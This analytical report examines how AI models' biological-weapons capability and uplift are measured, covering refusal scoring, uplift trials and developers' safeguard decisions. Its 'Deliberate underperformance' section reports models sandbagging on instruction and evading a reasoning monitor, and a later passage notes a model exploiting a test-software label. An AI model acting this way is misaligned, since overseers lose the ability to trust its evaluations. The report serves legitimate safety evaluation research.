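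| | Accuracy | Index at 5% compliance | Index at 95% compliance | Index at 95%, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The random guesser has no knowledge, but it scores 0.24 as long as it answers, which is several times the score of the largest Llama model with its refusals in place. A model can therefore get a high index mostly by answering instead of refusing.

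Part of this is easy to fix. After correcting for the 25% that guessing alone would get right, the share of questions a model really knows is roughly:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

For the smallest model this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.38. The largest model's corrected index is 0.76, twice the smallest model's.

Even 0.38 does not show that the small model is dangerous. Its accuracy was measured on harmless multiple-choice questions with four options, while its compliance was measured on dangerous open-ended questions. The judging model decides whether a reply complied, but nobody checks whether the reply was correct. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model that gets about 55% of the harmless questions right would also get 55% of the dangerous ones right. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if models are worse at the dangerous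 questions, the index overstates the danger.

The index also counts each correct answer as adding the same amount of danger, but building a weapon requires getting many steps right. Suppose a task has ten steps, the person depends on the model for all of them, and one error ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time would complete the task about once in 10,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete it about once in nine. Real projects allow for correction and retries, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a model with half the index could pose far less than half the danger.

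The index also has no baseline, such as a textbook or a search engine, to compare the model with, and no value marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. However, it does separate the smallest model from the largest when refusals are removed, but not when the models are tested as released.

### Refusals that remain

A version described as having no safeguards may still have some. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" continued to refuse some requests. Each refusal lowers the model's score, which makes the model look less capable than it is and its safeguards less necessary.

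Testers can account for refusals by reporting a range of scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's most capable broadly released model as of September 2026, gives two scores for each test of basic laboratory skill. The lower score gives no credit for refusals. The higher score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper limit on what the model could have scored under the same conditions.

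| Test | Expert threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Whether Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are treated. It passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench, and fails ProtocolQA, however refusals are treated.

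That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasions, and 6 wrong answers. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused or evaded questions right. It got 38 of the 44 it answered fully right, or 86%, so it probably would have passed. However, the questions it refused may have been harder.

OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training that made the model refuse more often, not to greater ability. Under this scoring method, a model trained to refuse everything would get an adjusted score of 100%. A LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, likewise calls the few large gains probable artifacts of the adjustment, and it lowers its estimate of Astra's capability based on the biology tests as a whole.

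SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions and calculates accuracy on the rest. This works when refusals are rare. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered in a test about dangerous pathogens, but it refused over 90% of the test's questions. The few it answered could easily have been the easiest.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at the DNA-screening task, yet usually submitted a partly correct answer. In one protein-design task, the model stated a refusal in every run but often went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. Testers would overestimate the safeguard if they counted those replies as refusals, and would underestimate the model's capability if they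 left them out.

Running a helpful-only version avoids most of these problems. OpenAI did this for Astra on several tests tied to its "Critical" threshold, which is above "High" and concerns helping experts develop new threats. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 with its usual training and 0.35 in the helpful-only version, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Removing refusals made almost no difference to the scores, so refusals cannot explain why Astra fell short.

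### Too little effort

A model may score low both with and without its safeguards because the testers did too little to bring out its ability. Ruling out a capability means concluding from tests that the model is below a threshold. A brief test with simple prompts can seldom support more than the weaker conclusion that the model was not shown to be above the threshold.

The gpt-oss study made a greater effort than most. Besides the extra training, the team let the biology version browse the web, which accounted for much of its improvement. They also had it answer the same question many times and used the most common answer, but this did not help. In cybersecurity, the team tried several other methods, and none raised the score by more than four percentage points. When so many different methods fail, an easy improvement is less likely to exist.

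Wallace and colleagues still list ways they might have fallen short. Their specialist training sets were small and left out some skills, and their tools were basic. Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked most urgent. One result was TroubleshootingBench, a new test whose questions the model could not have seen online.

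The number of attempts also affects the result. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the scores they had that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably could not.

Removing safeguards can damage a model. One of the two removal methods that Dombrowski and colleagues used typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. This damage did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. A tester who used only the damaged version could mistake the damage for a lack of ability, so the altered model is worth checking on ordinary tasks first.

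### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this undetected. When told to underperform on WMDP, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A drop that large could move a model from above a threshold to below it.

OpenAI then had a second AI system monitor the models' written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of the questions that Sol had deliberately failed but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Another monitor, from the system OpenAI uses on its models in ordinary operation, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

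These findings show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), they come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. When the instructions only mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra did not hide its sandbagging on WMDP. But testing a helpful-only version does not solve the problem, because a model with its refusals removed can still give wrong answers on purpose.

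Anthropic looked for the same behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. It had another model search 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only version, for refusals, deliberate errors and half-hearted answers. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious cases and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledged that this method could easily miss subtle sandbagging that Opus 4.6 never mentioned in its reasoning.

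Testers can also compare the model's scores on dangerous subjects with its scores on closely related harmless ones. If a model does well in general molecular biology but unexpectedly badly in virology, the testers should find out why before they accept the low score. Extra training of the kind used on gpt-oss may also help, because it rewards the model for answering correctly.

### Tests that are too easy, and the Virology Capabilities Test

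The opposite error is to credit a model with a dangerous capability because it passed an easy test. WMDP is now saturated, meaning that strong models all score near the top, so it is of little use for comparing them. Astra normally scores 84.8%, almost the same as the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, which scored roughly 85% on the biology questions. The two results come from different selections of questions, so the comparison is not exact, but nobody would conclude from it that the models are equally capable.

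SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. It has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as why an experiment failed. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. A random guess is right about once in 16 times with four statements and about once in 1,000 times with ten.

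Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1% on the test. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th-percentile expert score, and models passed it some time ago. In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, higher than any expert's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, and Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's own test, which excluded refusals.

These scores are good evidence that the models know a lot of practical virology, but weaker evidence of what they know about weapons. SecureBio chose methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out openly hazardous material. As a result, models seldom refuse the questions. GPT-5.5 refused none, so its score needed no adjustment for refusals. But the test does not cover the requests that safeguards are mainly meant to block.

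What "better than experts" means can also depend on the questions and the scoring. For an earlier, 350-question version of the test, OpenAI gave an average human score of 40%. A model scoring 35% would have been below that average but well above the average expert score on the current version.

OpenAI is replacing some of its tests. It is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because Astra and similar models may have saturated them. It has already dropped two harder tests for other reasons. In one, models had to find the single protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told there was only one. Some earlier versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test's software. The other used a program's predictions to score DNA designs, so a model could have scored well by copying that program's mistakes.

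A developer can remain unsure whether a model has a capability even after the model outscores experts on several tests. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution, because the model passed three of the four tests of laboratory skill. The company says further studies of people doing real laboratory work with a model's help may change that conclusion.

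## Testing whether people achieve more with the model

Uplift depends on what people achieve with a model, while a high test score only shows what the model knows. To measure uplift directly, researchers give some people a model, leave others with the baseline, set everyone the same task and compare the results. These trials are slow and rare, but they come closest to testing the claim behind a safeguard.

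### How an uplift trial works

Each design choice corresponds to part of that claim. The participants stand in for the actor, so a claim about beginners needs a trial with beginners. The task is a harmless version of the dangerous one. The control group usually has internet access but no AI tools. A trial cannot measure the resulting harm, so an auditor has to estimate it separately.

The organizers assign people to groups at random, so that neither group is likely to have much more talent or experience than the other. They should define success before the trial starts, and the people who score the results should not know who had the model. The participants do know, which could affect how confident they are or how hard they try.

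If people achieve no more with the released model than without it, the model may have refused to help or been unable to, as in tests of the model alone. If they also achieve no more with a version that has no safeguards, the safeguards had nothing to prevent, at least for those people and that task.

An ideal trial would therefore have three groups: one with only the internet, one with the released model, and one with a version of the model without safeguards. The difference in results between the first and third groups would show how much uplift there is to prevent, and the difference between the second and third would show how much of it the safeguards prevent. Most public trials have had only two groups.

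### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

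Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They began by practicing with micropipettes, which measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and getting cells to produce virus particles. In the last task, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. For safety, participants worked with adeno-associated virus, which causes no disease and cannot replicate on its own.

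The organizers gave each participant a goal but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. They could read online forums but could not post on them or message anyone for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the assignment. The models ran without safety classifiers, though they may have kept their refusal training. Any refusal training probably had little effect, because the tasks were routine and harmless.

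The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%.

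| Task | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Cell culture showed the strongest sign of uplift. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by chance alone.

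The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for every step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the AI group reached it. The results for these steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model of how far each person got gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

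After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but the trial could not establish that it did.

### How large an effect the trial could miss

The organizers had planned for much higher success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. Because so few people finished, the trial had far less statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect.

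Suppose AI truly doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 76 people per group, we would expect about five successes without AI and ten with it. Luck alone can easily shift numbers that small. The typical size of the chance variation in the difference between the groups, the standard error, is:

standard error = √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.048

The true difference of 0.066 is about 1.37 standard errors. In a standard two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction, a difference is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference would be that large in about 28% of trials, so the other 72% would fail to detect a real doubling.

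For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320

The 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The test would therefore need about 640 people in total, more than four times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. By the same approximation, this raises the chance of detecting a doubling to about 39% and lowers the number needed to about 250 per group. They calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect. By any of these figures, the trial was more likely to miss a doubling than to detect it.

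The trial did limit how large the effect could plausibly be. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. This range includes a doubling (a gain of 6.6 points) but excludes the gain of about 22 points that the organizers had planned for.

To rule out a capability, testers should therefore decide in advance how large a gain would matter and check whether the whole interval lies below it. This trial would have ruled out a ten-point gain but been inconclusive about a five-point one. Even if AI made no difference, a trial with the same success rate would need nearly 390 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point gain.

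### What the result means for safeguards

The result is evidence only against the claim that mid-2025 models greatly increased a novice's chance of completing this laboratory work. A classifier whose only purpose was to prevent such an increase was probably preventing much less than many experts had assumed. Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, was the first for which Anthropic turned on its stronger biological safeguards.

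The trial does not show that those safeguards were vacuous. A doubling could have gone undetected, and even a gain of 6.9 points would mean about seven more successes for every hundred people who tried. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made pieces of DNA, so the trial could not measure whether the model helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It also did not test choosing a pathogen, releasing it, or combining the tasks into one continuous project. A safeguard might prevent harm at any of those stages.

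Someone with a strong motive might also keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The organizers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, which may not have made them as persistent as someone planning an attack. But an attacker would have to work in secret and without a well-stocked laboratory, which would lower the chance of success with or without AI.

How much the result should change someone's view depends on what they expected. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it, a 15-point gain that the result's confidence interval excludes. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and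 40%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, because the trial showed that a large effect was unlikely but could not rule out a smaller one.

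### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows how little one can conclude from a handful of people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to insert a plasmid into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took three days, and everyone could try it twice.

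On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had done so. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in three samples from the AI group and two from the internet group.

These numbers are compatible with a large uplift or none. If AI had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish on the first attempt, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced any difference between the groups.

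The staff's observations during the pilot were more useful. In early sessions, participants used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some people found that its long answers slowed the work down.

From this experience, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how people use AI rather than on statistical significance. Close observation can identify the stage at which a model helps, and so where a safeguard might work. They suggest, for example, that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, although that would also affect students and technicians. But to judge whether a safeguard is vacuous, an auditor also needs to estimate the size of the uplift, and five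 people per group are too few for that.

They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, because a trial cannot detect uplift if everyone succeeds without AI. The Active Site trial met that condition, but it also illustrates the drawback that when few people succeed even with AI, a trial needs hundreds of participants to detect a difference. Scoring the intermediate steps, as both trials did, partly solves this problem.

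### Trials on paper

Most earlier trials measured written plans or answers. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat. The experts used a research version that did not refuse such questions. Their accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The research organization RAND published a trial the same year in which people planned a biological attack with or without a language model. It also found no significant difference, but participants used public models and had trouble with refusals, so the trial does not show what the models could have contributed.

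Later models made a much larger difference on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of these problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming and design tasks, most completing one each.

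With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.4 times as high. According to the study's summary, they were about four times as accurate, but that figure refers to the odds of a correct answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Those odds were 4.16 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts, who worked without AI, scored 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, and experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts outscored novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so novices with AI might not have beaten them on the first two tests if both groups had had unlimited time.

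AI made no measurable difference in one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper. If so, part of the uplift in the other tasks may have come from AI helping novices find the right information rather than understand it. Help with finding information would still matter to an attacker, but a safeguard could not keep the information from an attacker who already had the paper.

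The models in this study kept their safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used the models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This result does not fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because models seldom refuse the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, so participants probably had little to get past on that test. The study does show that novices could still get a good deal of practical biological knowledge with the safeguards in place, much of which students and researchers also need.

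### Why paper and laboratory results diverge

The difference between the two trials' results more likely comes from the work itself and how people used the models than from the models or the participants. Both trials used models from about the same time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain it. The participants differed, but those in the laboratory trial were, if anything, better prepared, since most studied science or engineering.

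A written question describes a problem in terms an expert has chosen, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that the cells look unhealthy and then work out which details to tell the model. About 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, points to a similar problem in tests of the models themselves, which may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work if they are built on charts and images selected for scientific papers.

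Some skills are also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, in *Scientific American*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that trained scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

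The models also gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain the results. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's chat records and notebooks. It focuses on a step in the cloning task that needs no manual skill, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

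Only 29 of the 60 people who requested materials could have succeeded at the laboratory part. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29. The original analysis counted 56 people as having asked for the correct materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had also asked for incorrect pieces.

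Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift, but how much more is hard to predict because the people who chose the wrong DNA might also have failed in the laboratory. The control group also had to choose DNA and did slightly better at cloning overall, so the errors show where the AI group got stuck, but they don't show that AI made the task harder.

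Even on written tests, people using the models often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices using AI. Novices may ignore good advice or choose the wrong answer when two models disagree. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that AI was no help, because people who were struggling may have asked it more questions.

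Written tests give novices credit for each correct answer, but the main laboratory measure counted only people who completed all three core tasks, so a model could help with one task without changing the final result. This stricter measure is more relevant to a threat model in which the attacker has to complete every step alone, though results for the separate tasks may be more informative if the attacker needs help with only one step.

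### Trials with experts

Anthropic has also run trials with biologists who have doctorates. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that experts with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virus-reconstruction task as experts with only the internet. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a later trial in which experts earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it. None of the plans was fully workable.

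These scores suggest that the models gave experts real help with planning. They do not measure how often an expert would succeed in a laboratory, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that ruins the experiment. Anthropic's earlier trials with novices have the same limitation and were very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

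No public trial appears to have tested experts using AI for this kind of laboratory work. Some critics of the Active Site trial consider this the most important gap. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, so they should be able to get dangerous help from a model before novices can. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial, experts may already have had such help for a long time. The critics also point out that past attackers were not all novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

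The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to kill on a large scale, that would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 people among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. A model would then add as many successful attacks by novices as by experts even if it raised each novice's chance of success by only 1/1,500 as much as each expert's.

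This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than other people to attempt an attack, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that novices gain something from the model. If the model's help is not enough for any novice to complete the work, the number of novices is irrelevant. Experts may also gain little, because some already know how to do the work and have access to a laboratory.

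An auditor can avoid part of the dispute by testing the kind of people the claim is about. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Anthropic's former CBRN-3 threshold both concern people with a basic technical background, so the Active Site participants were a suitable group. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced expert teams, so a study of undergraduates could not test it, however large the study. Many plausible attackers fall between these two groups, such as someone with a biology degree who lacks one particular skill.

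In April 2026, three specialists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours testing which high-risk questions early versions of GPT-5.5 would answer. They judged that the model was probably less helpful to novices because it gave general guidance but withheld practical detail. They thought experienced people might still benefit from its research advice and its help with biological design software. This was expert opinion without a control group, but it suggests which comparisons a trial should include.

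Comparing experts is difficult because their skills vary widely. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. Each expert then serves as their own control. The tasks have to be equally difficult, and experts must not learn anything from the first task that helps with the second.

### Keeping trials up to date

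Trials like these take too long to fit companies' release schedules, according to a METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The researcher therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using faster tests on the models released in between. The trials would show how well the faster tests predict what people can do with a model.

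The proposal works only if developers can strengthen safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Developers of open-weight models therefore need the evidence before release.

The second lesson is that finding people who can organize a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million to develop LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Four organizers worked on the trial for more than a year. Adding another model is relatively cheap once the participants are in place, but adding several hundred participants to detect smaller effects would presumably cost much more.

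Third, trials for other threat models will be harder, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new. Fourth, a trial measures the model's capability together with the participants' skill in using it. If people get better at using AI, or other companies build easier tools around the same model, uplift can increase without any change in the model. METR's researcher therefore regards trials as the best single kind of evidence, but not a replacement for the others.

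The public uplift trial with the newest models was outside biology. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that gives an AI model further training. Organizers randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. Because the comparison group used an older model rather than the internet, the result shows how much the newer model improved on the older one, not how much AI helped overall.

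No comparable biology trial with models from late 2026 appears to be public. After learning the results of the first trial, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the new analysis of the DNA errors. Most had been wrong about the first trial, although in the opposite direction.

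Lastly, the researcher advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took months to develop, and using a safeguard early lets a company find and correct false refusals. The researcher distinguishes when to start work on a safeguard from when it must work reliably, and recommends deciding in advance which trial results would require reliable operation.

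## How often safeguards are deployed without the capability being shown

Developers often turn on safeguards before anyone has shown that a model needs them, as METR's researcher recommends. It is hard to say exactly how often, because the system cards and safety reports that announce these decisions each cover one model at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers' evidence, not their safeguards, and listed an uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, contract workers in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

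The institute listed no trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run its trial with GPT-4 in 2024, so the count probably covers only newer models. The count suggests that most of the seven developers had not measured whether people achieved more with their current models, but it does not show how many had vacuous safeguards.

### Fourteen decisions

The table lists 14 decisions from 2025 and 2026 about biological weapons or CBRN weapons in general. The table includes a model if published documents gave both the developer's conclusion about a capability threshold and the accompanying safeguards. "Undetermined" means that the developer applied safeguards without having shown the capability or ruled it out. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's current thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons.

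| Date | Model | Domain | Safeguard | Was the capability shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN | Refusal training | Ruled out |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN | Refusal training, biology classifiers, stronger security | Undetermined |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | CBRN | Refusal training | Ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Biology and chemistry | Safeguards for "High" models | Undetermined |
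| Aug 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | Biology and chemistry | Safeguards for "High" models | Undetermined |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | Biology | Refusal training, data filtering | Ruled out |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Precautionary measures | Undetermined, later ruled out |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN | Precautionary measures | Ruled out |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CBRN | Precautionary measures | Ruled out |
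| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Biology and chemistry | Equivalent to those of Opus 4 | CB-1 undetermined, CB-2 ruled out |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Biology and chemistry | Classifiers, limits on dual-use biology | CB-1 undetermined, CB-2 ruled out |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Biology and chemistry | Classifiers | CB-1 undetermined, CB-2 ruled out |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Classifiers, limits on dual-use biology | CB-1 undetermined, CB-2 ruled out |
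| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry | Safeguards for "High" models | "High" undetermined, "Critical" ruled out |

None of the 14 decisions was based on a clear finding that the model had the capability. It was undetermined whether eight of the models had reached the lower threshold (or the only threshold, if there was just one), and five were below it. Google DeepMind first treated the question as undetermined for the remaining model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and later ruled the capability out.

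These numbers do not give a rate for the industry. All 14 decisions come from three companies that publish unusually detailed reports, and seven are Anthropic's. The decisions are not independent either, since a developer that cannot rule out a capability in one model will seldom rule it out in a stronger successor. The table stops in September 2026 and leaves out cybersecurity, where OpenAI did conclude that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold.

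In the eight undetermined cases, the public evidence cannot show whether the safeguard prevents anything. These cases do not count as vacuous safeguards, because the model may well have the capability.

### The ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has documented the Opus 4 decision more fully than most such decisions. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic explained when it released Opus 4 that the policy also required ASL-3 if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below the threshold.

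Anthropic judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below CBRN-3 for ASL-2, but noticed some improvement on proxy tests of biological weaponization. After releasing that model, it decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they might be required and expected to need practice in refining them.

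Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tests, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, but it did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4.

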